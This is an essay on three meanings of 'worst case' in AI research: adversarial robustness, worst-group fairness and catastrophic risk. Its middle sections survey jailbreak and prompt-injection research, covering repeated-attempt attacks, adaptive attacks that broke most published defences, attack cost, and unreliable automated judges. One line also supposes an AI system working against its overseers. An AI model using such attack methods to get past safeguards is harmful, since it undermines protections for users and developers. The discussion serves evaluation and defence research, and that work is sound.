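# Three meanings of "worst case" in adversarial robustness, fairness and catastrophic-risk research

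## What does "worst case" leave unsaid?

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), a "worst case" is the member of a set of possibilities that turns out worst, and the set differs by field. Adversarial robustness is about how well a system performs when an adversary chooses its inputs, so the worst case is the input, among those the adversary can choose, on which the system performs worst. In fairness research, it is the group of people for whom the system performs worst. In research on catastrophic risk, which is the chance of very large-scale harm such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control, it is the most harmful outcome that the system could help bring about.

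A model here is a program that turns an input (a photograph, a question, a patient's record) into an output (a label, an answer, a recommended dose). Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To judge it, they need a loss, a number that is higher the worse an answer is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its average over many inputs is the error rate. The average case is performance averaged over the inputs that developers expect a system to receive. It is the usual measure even where safety is at stake, and Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) object to that in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. They argue that a medical treatment policy should work well across patients on average and also spare each patient the worst-case outcome.

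A model can perform well on average and still do very poorly on some groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image model to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. The model classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly, but when they were divided into four groups by hair colour and gender, its accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%, which is worse than random guessing. Blond men, one of the four groups, appeared in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. A model could misclassify every photograph in a group that makes up that share of the data and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

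Three research communities that share many members talk about worst cases. Researchers in mainstream machine learning mostly study performance, those in AI ethics mostly study present-day harms and justice, and those in AI safety mostly study severe risks from AI. The communities do not correspond exactly to the three senses. The hair-colour study is a mainstream paper that gives equity as one of its motives, though the "groups" in its other experiments were bird photographs sorted by background and sentence pairs sorted by whether they contained a negation. AI safety researchers also spend much effort on worst inputs. Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, uses the mathematics of robustness to study fairness but warns that the two "are not the same thing, but they are deeply related".

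### An invented example

In an invented example, hospitals use an assistant that answers questions about medication. Patients in groups A, B and C send 80%, 15% and 5% of the queries, and the assistant's error rates for them are 2%, 4% and 12%. The average error rate is therefore 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.8%, or 28,000 wrong answers per million queries. Group C receives 6,000 of these, about 21% of the errors, although it sends only 5% of the queries.

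For 60% of queries, an adversary can find a rewording that produces a dangerous answer. Even without an adversary, a faulty update that reached every hospital at once could harm 50,000 patients. The assumed chance of this is 1 in 10,000 a year.

Three engineers asked for the assistant's worst case could truthfully reply "12%", "60%" and "50,000 patients". Ranking these figures would be a mistake because they measure different things. The 12% is the share of answers that are wrong for group C in ordinary use, including many that may be harmless. The 60% is the share of queries for which some rewording produces a dangerous answer, and no patient will encounter such a rewording if nobody attacks the assistant. The 50,000 is a number of people, so comparing it with a percentage of answers would require much more information.

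### The three senses in one notation

Write x for an input and L(x) for the loss on the model's answer to it. The average case is

avg over x of L(x)

where each input counts in proportion to how often it turns up. For the assistant, with loss 1 for a wrong answer, this is 2.8%.

For the worst input, let S(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the adversary may submit. The measure is

avg over x of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(x′) ]

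*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, centres on this formula, which is written here in simpler symbols. The paper deals with images, and its S(x) contains every image that differs from the original by at most a small fixed amount at each pixel. The loss is measured against the right answer for the original x, so the formula makes sense only if the alterations don't change the right answer. With a loss of 1 for a dangerous answer, the assistant scores 60%.

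For the worst-served group, let G be the set of groups under comparison. The measure is

max over g in G of [ avg over x from g of L(x) ]

which is what Sagawa and colleagues computed for the photographs, and which comes to 12% for the assistant. Both formulas contain one maximum and one average, but in opposite order, and the order matters. In the worst-input formula the adversary takes each query as it arrives and looks for the worst version of that particular query. In the group formula nobody alters a query, and the maximum comes only after the averaging is done. Dropping the average altogether would be no improvement. The maximum of L(x) over every query is 1 for any system that ever makes a mistake, so it cannot tell a 2.8% error rate from a 50% one.

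For the worst outcome, let W be the set of outcomes under consideration and H(w) the harm in outcome w:

max over w in W of H(w)

H is a score for a state of the world and involves neither x nor L. The same wrong answer can do very different amounts of harm depending on how many hospitals act on it before someone notices. The assistant's 50,000 is the maximum only if W contains nothing worse, which the example assumes.

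### Five missing details

"Worst case" becomes a definite claim once five things are specified: the range searched, the quantity scored, who or what selects the worst member of that range, what is still averaged, and the role of probability. For the assistant, they are as follows.

| | Worst input | Worst-served group | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range searched | Permitted rewordings of each query | Groups A, B and C | Possible outcomes of a faulty update |
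| Quantity scored | Dangerous answers | Wrong answers | Patients harmed |
| Selector | An adversary | Nobody; a comparison of error rates picks out the group | Accident |
| Remaining average | Across queries | Across queries within each group | None |
| Role of probability | Counts for which queries arrive, not for which rewording follows | Counts within a group, not for the group's share of queries | None in the 50,000 itself |
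| Figure | 60% | 12% | 50,000 patients |

A worst-case figure depends largely on the range of cases searched. Adding cases can raise the maximum but never lower it, so anyone can improve the figure by searching less. If the adversary could change only one word per query, the 60% would fall or stay the same, even though the assistant had not changed. Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, complains in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on worst-case decision rules, that many analyses test a decision only against small departures from one expected state of affairs. A decision that survives those may fail elsewhere, and he wants analysts to justify leaving the rest out. But a range can also be too wide. Sagawa and colleagues point out that training against a very general family of possible test conditions can produce overly pessimistic models, built for implausible conditions. They chose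 named groups partly for that reason.

The selector matters because an adversary reacts. If the developers block one dangerous rewording, the adversary looks for another, and records of past queries do little to predict what it will try next. Group C and a faulty update do not search for flaws in the assistant, so past frequencies are at least some guide for them. Mathematicians, for convenience, blur this difference by writing every maximum as an opponent's move, and Cousins states explicitly that the opponent in his own models is not literal. In AI safety, the selector could also be an AI system that works against the people overseeing it.

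A worst-group figure still averages over the people within each group, which is easy to overlook. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes the worst-group objective as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. The philosopher John Rawls held that a society should give priority to its least well-off members, whereas utilitarians add up or average everyone's welfare. In the assistant's case, suppose that group C consists of two equal halves with error rates of 4% and 20%, which still average 12%, as before. An analyst who lists the halves separately will report an error rate of 20% for the worst-served group, even though the assistant's answers are the same.

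### From the average to the maximum

Much practical work on risk uses summaries that fall between the average and the maximum. Suppose a pharmacist scores twenty of the assistant's answers for harm. Ten answers score 0, five score 1, two score 2, and the other three score 3, 6 and 10.

The average is 1.4. The 90% quantile, which people in finance call value at risk, is the lowest score that at least 90% of the answers do not exceed, and here it is 3. The size of the scores above it has no effect, so it would still be 3 if the worst answer had scored 1,000 instead of 10. The tail average, or conditional value at risk, is the mean loss over a stated worst share of cases. For the worst 10%, which is two answers, it is (6 + 10) / 2 = 8. Engineers also call it a superquantile because, as *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) explains, it equals the quantile plus a term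 that is never negative. The maximum is 10.

Löhr and colleagues note that the tail average equals the ordinary average when the worst share is 100% of cases, and approaches the maximum as the share shrinks towards zero. They also define it equivalently as the highest average that reweighting the cases can produce, with a cap on the weight of any one case. For the worst 5%, the cap is twenty times the normal weight. Counting only group C's queries, which are 5% of the total, is one such reweighting, so the group's error rate cannot exceed the 5% tail average. It can be far lower, because the tail collects the worst results regardless of who received them, while a group's results include good ones too. The assistant's errors make up 2.8% of queries and all fall within the worst 5%, so 56% of that tail is wrong answers, compared with 12% in group C.

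For the pharmacist's scores, each summary is more pessimistic than the one before. This pattern fails at one point when disasters are rare, as in the faulty update.

| Summary | Harm score, twenty answers | Patients harmed per year by a faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.4 | 5 |
| 90% quantile | 3 | 0 |
| Tail average, worst 10% | 8 | 50 |
| Maximum | 10 | 50,000 |

In almost every year the update harms no patients, but in one year in 10,000 it harms 50,000. The average is therefore five patients a year, although no year has five. The quantile is zero at both the 99% and 99.9% levels, because more than 99.9% of years are harmless. A safety case based on these quantiles alone would show no risk.

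All of these figures except the maximum depend on the assumed chance. If it were 1 in 1,000, the average would be 50 and the tail average 500. Nobody could collect enough records of the assistant's use in a lifetime to determine which chance is right. This is an extreme form of a problem that Löhr and colleagues describe for tail averages in general: estimates tend to be least reliable in the tail of the distribution, where the tail average is most sensitive to them.

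### Wald's maximin rule

The statistician Abraham Wald faced the same difficulty in a general form, and the practice of planning for a maximum owes much to his answer. His rule is to judge each available decision by its worst result and choose the one whose worst result is least bad. It is called "maximin" when the results are gains and "minimax" when they are losses. Wald outlined the approach in 1939, and in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) he called it a reasonable solution when the probabilities of the possible states of the world do not exist or the experimenter does not know them. He pictured a game against Nature and conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want to harm the experimenter, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. How much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games is disputed, according to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics.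 Wald's original rule minimises the maximum expected loss, so it has the same form as the group formula, a maximum of averages. Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to him. The rule is connected to fairness through Rawls, who asked what society people would choose if they did not know their place in it. Cousins reads his answer, to make the worst-off as well off as possible, as an application of Wald's rule, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) uses Rawls's name for methods that minimise a model's loss on the least advantaged subgroup.

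A common objection to Wald's rule is that it is too cautious. Sniedovich gives an example with four options and ten scenarios. One option pays 3 in every scenario. The other three pay about 450 on average, but each has a single bad scenario in which it pays 0, 1 or 2. The rule selects the option that pays 3. Sniedovich replies that the lost income is an insurance premium, which is sensible for someone with good reason to rank decisions by their worst results and foolish otherwise. An adversary supplies such a reason, because an adversary who finds a dangerous rewording will use it, however rare such rewordings are. It is less clear whether the faulty update does. The update has some frequency, even if nobody knows what it is, and a hospital deciding how much to spend on preventing it needs to consider that frequency as well as the 50,000.

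## What is the worst input an adversary can find?

The worst-input formula in the previous section scores a finished model. Mądry and colleagues also use it to train one, by putting a minimum in front:

min over θ of ( avg over x of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(x′) ] )

The expression inside the outer brackets is unchanged. For each ordinary input x, the adversary picks the worst of the permitted alterations S(x), so "worst" means the worst input close to one a user might have sent anyway. The new symbol, θ, stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer wants the θ that makes the whole average smallest.

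Suppose a toy model computes 3a − 2b from two measurements and answers "cat" if the result is positive. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the result is 1.2. An adversary who may shift each measurement by at most 0.1 will lower a and raise b, which gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the answer is still "cat". Shifts of up to 0.3 can lower the result to −0.3, which changes the answer. Because the model is so simple, shifting each measurement as far as allowed gives the exact worst case. The result drops by five times the permitted shift, so the answer cannot change if that shift is below 0.24.

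Image models don't allow this shortcut, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, stores each photograph as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual rule lets the adversary raise or lower each number by up to 8, which allows as many as 17^3072 versions of a photograph, too many to try them all. Mądry and colleagues instead use an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in a direction that raises the loss, bringing it back into the permitted range whenever it strays outside. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were very close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on the same kind of information would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated inputs with much higher losses might exist.

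Adversarial training runs this search at each training step. The developer replaces the training images with the altered versions the attack has just found, and adjusts θ so that the model classifies them correctly. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model this way, and it classified 46% of images correctly under their own strongest attack.

### What the adversary knows and may change

S(x) is one part of a threat model, which states what an adversary wants, knows and can change. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven published defences, lists things that an adversary might or might not know: the model's design and parameters, its training method and data, and any randomness in its operation. A developer may assume that some of these stay secret, but according to the paper, a convincing threat model must at least let the adversary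 know the design and training method and query the model.

A threat model also limits which attacks count against a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) holds that if a developer claims robustness to changes up to a stated size, an attack that uses another kind of change does not break the defence, though it may show that the defence is of little practical use. Every threat model in this section excludes, for example, an adversary who retrains the model.

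### Failed attacks and certificates

A successful attack proves that the model gets that input wrong, since anyone can run the model on it and check, but a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, gives an idea of how much progress researchers have made. These are four of its CIFAR-10 entries, from an April 2026 copy.

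| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under the best known attack | Accuracy with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0% | None given |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | None given |
| Highest robust accuracy | 93.68% | 73.71% | None given |
| A model trained for provable robustness | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

The third row is the current record, set in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the same model first. The model misclassifies 26.29% of images under attack, including the 6.32% of all images that it gets wrong without an attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy RobustBench lists is 42.66%.

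Every figure in the attack column is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. The leaderboard runs a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack on every model. Its founding paper, *RobustBench*, also invites outsiders to submit attacks adapted to particular defences, so that developers don't simply learn to beat the standard set. One entry adds a component to the record-holding model. This version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be a new record, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists it as the most robust model. An attack adapted to the added component reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original model.

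A certificate is a proof that no permitted alteration of a given image changes the model's answer, like the limit of 0.24 for the toy model. For a neural network, the proof usually comes from calculating how far the scores could move. The calculation may overestimate this movement, so it can fail to certify an image that is in fact secure. In the table's last row, the proof covers 32.24% of the test images, and attacks fail on 32.64%. The true figure must lie between the two, a gap of 40 images in a test set of 10,000, but nobody knows the record-holder's true figure this precisely.

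The certificate covers only shifts of up to 8 in each number, for the photographs in the test set, so it doesn't apply to a rotated photograph. This model also misclassifies more than half of ordinary images.

Attack-tested models also lose ordinary accuracy, though less dramatically. Bunzel compared 186 of them with undefended models. When the two models had the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the rule used here, and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. Only about half of the models had an exact counterpart. These averages cover all images, so they don't show whether the loss is even across the classes.

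### From pictures to text

S(x) is much harder to define for text. Deleting "not" from a question about medication is a tiny change that reverses the right answer, while a complete rewording may leave the answer unchanged. A limit on the size of the change therefore allows some edits that alter the right answer and excludes some that preserve it.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its developers trained it to refuse. There is often no ordinary input that it must stay close to, so the adversary may write anything that elicits the forbidden help. Researchers therefore replace the ordinary inputs in the formula with a list of harmful requests, and the loss with a judgment of whether the answer is harmful. The result is the attack success rate, the share of those requests for which the adversary gets the help it wants. This is still an average, but over a list that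 researchers compiled, and the mix of requests may not match what real attackers ask for.

*Position* (2025) argues that adversarial research on language models is making no progress. It finds these problems less clearly defined than the older ones, and harder to solve and evaluate. A general-purpose model has no single task to secure. The paper adds that progress has been slow even on the "toy" problem of small changes to images, and a record that has stood since 2024 is consistent with that.

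### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when repeated. An adversary may need only one success, and can use a program to send thousands of requests. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 100 attempts it is about 9.5%, and with 3,000 it is about 95%.

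Real attempts are not identical, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose a model never complies with 99 of 100 harmful requests and complies with the other one in 10% of attempts. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts at every request will succeed on only that one, which is 1% of the list rather than the 63% expected if attempts were identical and independent. Real attempts are also not independent. An adversary who studies the refusals can improve the next attempt, while attempts that all fail for the same reason will keep failing. The developer may also notice a thousand strange requests and close the account.

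In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) address the differences between requests. They ran three automated attacks on two models, using 159 harmful requests and two automated judges, and used the first 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The obvious method is to apply the formula above to the success rate observed for each request. Its predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and every error was an underestimate.

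The request with a 0.1% chance shows why, because about 90% of the time it will produce no success in 100 attempts. The method then records a rate of zero and predicts that the request will never break, although 1,000 attempts would break it 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the way success chances vary across the whole list, which allows for small chances that a short test misses. Their predictions were off by only 1.66 points on average. In their approximation, going from n attempts to N multiplies the share of unbroken requests by (n/N)^α, where α comes from the fitted distribution. If α is 0.4 and 30% of requests have survived 100 attempts, about 12% will survive 1,000.

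Testing with few attempts can also misidentify the worst attack. Against one model, an attack that was less successful than another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth, and after 1,000 attempts its success rate was 92.62%, compared with 75.16% for the other. Feng and colleagues assume that attempts at the same request are independent, so their estimate does not cover an adversary who learns from failure.

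### Adversaries who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested what such an adversary can do against 12 recent defences. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider plants text where a model will read it, such as on a web page, to make the model act against its user. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. According to Nasr and colleagues, developers typically test defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against weak automated searches that aren't adapted to the particular defence.

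For each defence, the team chose the approach it thought most likely to work, adapted it to the defence, and used a great deal of computing power. The team also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. Most of the 12 defences then failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them are designed to keep the model focused on its user's instructions. They had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. The human competitors succeeded in every scenario they faced, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

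The defences were the same in both sets of tests, but the second set used a wider range of attacks, so the near-zero figures were accurate for the old attacks but misleading as worst cases. The new scores do not give a fair ranking of the 12 defences, because the team kept each paper's own tests, which differ. The team also tested each defence by itself. A company that combines several of them, watches for suspicious use and bans offenders might do better, but the team did not measure by how much.

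### The cost of an attack

Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defence can fail and deliberately leave aside how much effort that takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Risk Under Pressure* that this hides how much harder some models are to break than others. If one model fails on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts records a 100% attack success rate for both. The researchers therefore count the computing operations that an attack uses, including those of the model under attack and of the judge that checks its answers.

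Their tests covered ten models, with up to ten attempts per request. One attack that needed little computing succeeded on 98% of requests to a smaller model and 94% to a larger one from the same family, but reaching a 50% success rate took about 70% more computing on the larger model. Within a single model, the computing needed varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. Extra safety training on another model lowered the success rate from 98% to 75% for one attack and from 86% to 83% for a second, but raised it from 36% to 67% for a third. The model's worst result over the three attacks therefore improved from 98% to 83%, although a developer who had tried only the third would have concluded that the training made the model easier to attack.

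Researchers disagree about whether making attacks slower or more expensive counts as robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients* says that robustness has not increased if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues argue similarly about a defence that can be broken with a day of computation on a cluster of processors. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that real attackers have budgets, and that making attacks expensive could protect a system as effectively as making them fail.

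That is reasonable in principle, but their own figures suggest that the goal is still far off. The most compute-intensive attack took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or roughly one to three minutes each, which would deter hardly anyone with a reason to attack. Larger models would take more compute to attack (none of those tested had more than eight billion parameters), but an attacker who can reuse an attack needs to compute it only once, and attacks prepared on one small model worked on 15% of requests to a different one. The measure also leaves out human effort, and Nasr and colleagues found people to be the most effective attackers.

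### Who decides that an attack worked

A photograph's label settles whether a classifier's answer is wrong, but somebody has to read the answer to a harmful request, and that reader is usually another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with people. The study ran several attacks on four models, kept 6,642 answers that a fifth automated judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label them. By the paper's counts, the people agreed with the flag in 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper reverses the percentages for agreement and disagreement). On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges did little better than guessing. One judge correctly classified 45% of one model's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of another's.

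People labelled only answers that a judge had already flagged, so the sample contains many doubtful cases and none of the harmful answers that the first judge missed. It therefore doesn't show that automated judges are useless on every answer. It gives better support to the finding that judges inflate success rates, because the flagged answers are the ones that count as successes.

Repeated attempts make a judge's errors matter more. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, then 1,000 attempts will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on very many attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. False alarms may also have inflated the results of Feng and colleagues.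 For one attack on one model, they report 97.55% success after 1,000 attempts with one judge and 87.99% with the other. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so false alarms are less likely to explain their figures.

### Would a real adversary keep to the rules?

A more basic complaint is that research on small changes studies an adversary who doesn't exist. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to describe, if only in outline, at least one real situation that fits them. Such a situation is hard to find for the CIFAR-10 rule. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, draw on it or send a different picture, and has no reason to keep every pixel value within 8 of the original.

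In *The King Is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) make a related criticism of research on language. They say most researchers borrowed their idea of robustness from work on images, and so tested whether a model's answer stays the same when a few characters or words change. They argue for "semantic robustness", which is closer to what people mean by preserving a text's meaning. In their experiments, models that were robust in the older sense failed on complex features of language, and training for semantic robustness could improve performance on those features.

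Defenders of the older research can reply that it tests a necessary condition for robustness. An adversary who may alter a picture freely may also alter it slightly, so a model that fails against slight changes also fails against the freer adversary. The test is also clean, because the limit on changes is exact, the right answer is known, and laboratories can compare results. Mądry and colleagues come close to this position. They call robustness against well-defined adversaries "an important stepping stone" and accept that better measures of similarity between images are needed. They also give a reason unrelated to security, which is that a model that can be fooled by an imperceptible change has not learned the underlying concepts reliably.

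The answer works only if the real adversary can make the small changes. Someone who uploads image files can, but someone who can only put stickers on a road sign may not be able to, because they don't control individual pixels. Even if resisting small changes is necessary for complete robustness, it may not be worth the lost accuracy in a particular product. If attackers have easier methods and never bother with tiny changes, a developer who gives up several points of ordinary accuracy to defend against them gains very little. The test is therefore better for exposing false claims of robustness than for deciding what to deploy. Research on jailbreaks has the opposite problem, because people do attack language models but nobody can specify exactly what the attackers are allowed to try.

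### Ordinary errors and severity

Suppose the developers of the hospital assistant ensure that no rewording of any query produces a dangerous answer. The 60% in the earlier example then falls to zero. The error rate for group C can remain at 12%, because those patients were getting wrong answers to ordinary, unaltered questions, and the test did not separate queries by sender.

The test also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. An attack success rate usually gives every request on the list the same weight, so a defamatory article counts for as much as help with a serious cyberattack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even when the instructions would not have worked. An attack with a 1% success rate can therefore produce an answer that would kill people, even when most of the answers from an attack with a 90% rate would hurt nobody.

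## Which group does a system serve worst?

A developer can find errors like those of group C without an adversary by comparing the groups' average losses. The highest of these is the worst-group loss. If the developer measures accuracy instead, worst-group performance is the lowest group accuracy.

*Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested five commercial systems, now long out of date, on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the systems made about 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers, so the worst-group error rate was about 35%. People often confuse worst-group performance with the gap between the groups, which was 16 percentage points here, or with the ratio of the lower error rate to the higher, which was 0.54.

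These measures can rank systems in opposite orders, as in this invented example.

| System | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Worst-group accuracy | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | 80% | 10 points | 0.89 |
| Equalised | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 1 |
| Improved | 98% | 84% | 84% | 14 points | 0.86 |

Equalised ranks best of these systems and Improved ranks worst on the gap or the ratio. Ranking them by worst-group accuracy reverses the order, and members of both groups would be better off with Improved.

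High accuracy for the worst-served group limits the gap between groups. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if the worst-served group gets 95%, no other group can be more than 5 points ahead. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit to argue that raising the worst group's accuracy also reduces disparity. However, a gap of zero does not guarantee high accuracy, because every group could have the same low accuracy.

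### Levelling down

Replacing Original with Equalised is an example of levelling down, which means achieving equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many current fairness measures have this effect, because most researchers define fairness as a small gap between groups, achieved with as little loss of accuracy as possible.

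If nobody knows how to raise group B's accuracy above 80%, perhaps because there is too little data about its members, a developer can still close the gap by reversing one in eight of the system's yes-or-no answers about group A, chosen at random. This lowers group A's accuracy from 90% to 80% and does nothing for group B. In cancer screening, one of the examples that Mittelstadt and his co-authors use, this would mean missing more tumours in one group of patients because the system already misses too many in another.

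They instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach an acceptable level on the relevant measure, such as the share of cancers detected. A developer cannot meet such a requirement by harming the group that is ahead. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps a preference for equality but adds a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down.

Levelling down has also occurred in a deployed system. Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed in a legal settlement to reduce demographic differences in who sees certain ads, including ads for housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the resulting system by running real ads. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The compliance metrics didn't prevent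 this because they set no minimum for how many times the ads appear.

Defenders of parity, the requirement that groups fare equally, can accept all of this and still want to measure the gap. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) say that group comparisons test for structural injustice and were never a complete theory of who should get what. They imagine a teacher marking students who all deserve a B. The teacher gives a B to everyone in one group and a C to everyone in a much smaller group. Because the second group is so small, the marks barely vary overall, and only comparing the groups reveals the bias. A bank clerk who decides on loans by tossing a coin, however, treats both groups alike and would pass the comparison despite making terrible decisions. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi conclude that both the overall distribution and the difference between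 groups need testing.

A more philosophical reply uses Derek Parfit's distinction between two kinds of egalitarian. Some think inequality is bad in itself, so they have to say that Equalised is better than Original in at least one respect. Others object to inequality only when it results from wrongful treatment. They can condemn a hospital that neglected group B without claiming that harming group A would improve anything.

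Both replies seem right, within limits, to critics concerned with measurement, and Mittelstadt and his co-authors themselves accept parity as a diagnostic. But neither reply justifies training a model only to minimise the gap. Hertweck and her co-authors acknowledge that enforcing their own equality-based criteria could lower results for every group.

Some losses to the better-served group are unavoidable when resources are scarce. If a clinic has 100 appointments and gives ten more to group B, group A gets ten fewer. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these losses from any that a fairness method adds. The appointments group A loses go to group B, whereas the reversed answers in the earlier example help nobody.

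A worst-group rule never ranks Equalised above Original, but it has other weaknesses. It ranks accuracies of 90% and 80% equally with accuracies of 80% and 80%, because the minimum is the same. Researchers can fix this by also requiring that no group could do better without another doing worse. A harder problem is that the rule ranks 81% and 81% above 99% and 80%, even though one group loses 18 points so that the other can gain one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a wrong answer harms the people concerned, which accuracy does not measure.

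### Which groups are on the list?

Which group a system serves worst depends on which groups are compared. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) gives an example in which equal numbers of Black and white people pass a selection, as do equal numbers of men and women. But everyone who passes is either a Black man or a white woman. Comparing the results by race alone or by gender alone shows no disparity, even though no Black women or white men passed.

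They therefore compare every combination of the listed attributes, called intersections, and summarise the result with a min-max ratio, which is the lowest group value divided by the highest. A ratio of 1 means all groups have the same value.

The case study uses a model that predicts whether law students passed the bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers. The study measures the false negative rate, which is the share of passing students whom the model predicted to fail.

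| Groups compared | Lowest false negative rate | Highest false negative rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By race (two groups) | White, 1.02% | Non-white, 2.58% | 0.40 |
| By gender | Women, 0.63% | Men, 1.74% | 0.36 |
| By both (eight groups) | Asian women, 0.24% | Black men, 6.53% | 0.04 |

The model is the same in every row. Women as a whole have a lower rate than men, but the rate for Black women is 3.87%, compared with 1.49% for white men. Part of the change comes from splitting the two-group comparison's "non-white" category into Asian, Black and Hispanic.

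The ratio is an unreliable summary, though, because it would be zero if the model made no mistakes about Asian women, however small the other groups' error rates were. It also depends on whether the analyst counts failures or successes. Among students who passed, the model correctly predicted success for 99.76% of Asian women and 93.47% of Black men. The ratio of those figures is 0.94, so an analyst could report either 0.04 or 0.94 for the same predictions. The worst-group figure doesn't have this ambiguity, since a false negative rate of 6.53% is equivalent to a success rate of 93.47%.

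Splitting groups can expose a higher worst-group loss, as it did with the two halves of group C, but the number of intersections grows quickly as attributes are added. Five attributes with four values each produce 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 people would average fewer than ten people per combination. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that very small subgroups are a problem for their method and suggest adding tests of statistical significance.

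### The lowest score in a small sample

Suppose that a system has a true accuracy of exactly 90% for each of 20 groups, and a developer tests it on 50 people from each. In any one group the expected number of errors is five, but chance will produce more in some groups and fewer in others. The probability of nine or more errors in a particular group is about 6%. The probability that at least one of the 20 groups has nine or more is

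1 − 0.942^20 ≈ 0.70

The lowest score will typically be near 82%, or nine errors out of 50, and the highest will be around 97%. The developer will see a gap of about 15 points between groups that the system serves equally well.

Larger samples reduce the error. With 1,000 people per group, the lowest of the 20 scores will usually be about 88%. Testing the system again on new members of only the lowest-scoring group requires less data. If the 82% was bad luck, the new score will tend to be near 90%.

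*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common summaries of the differences between groups have this upward bias, and warns that developers who trust them may give up more accuracy than necessary. For one summary, the variance of the group scores, a simple correction is to subtract the variance that sampling alone would produce. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), a set of workshop slides, traces this correction to the statistician William Cochran. In the example, the sampling variance is 0.9 × 0.1 / 50 = 0.0018 for each group. The observed variance between groups would also be about 0.0018, so the corrected estimate is about zero. The slides add that the size of the bias can depend on how an analyst draws the groups, so results for two sets of groups are not directly comparable without a correction.

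Small samples can also hide real failures. If a system's true accuracy for a group is 80% and the test includes ten members of that group, the measured accuracy will be 90% or higher about 38% of the time. Leaving small groups out of a report avoids false alarms, but it also leaves out the people the developer knows least about.

### Groups without labels

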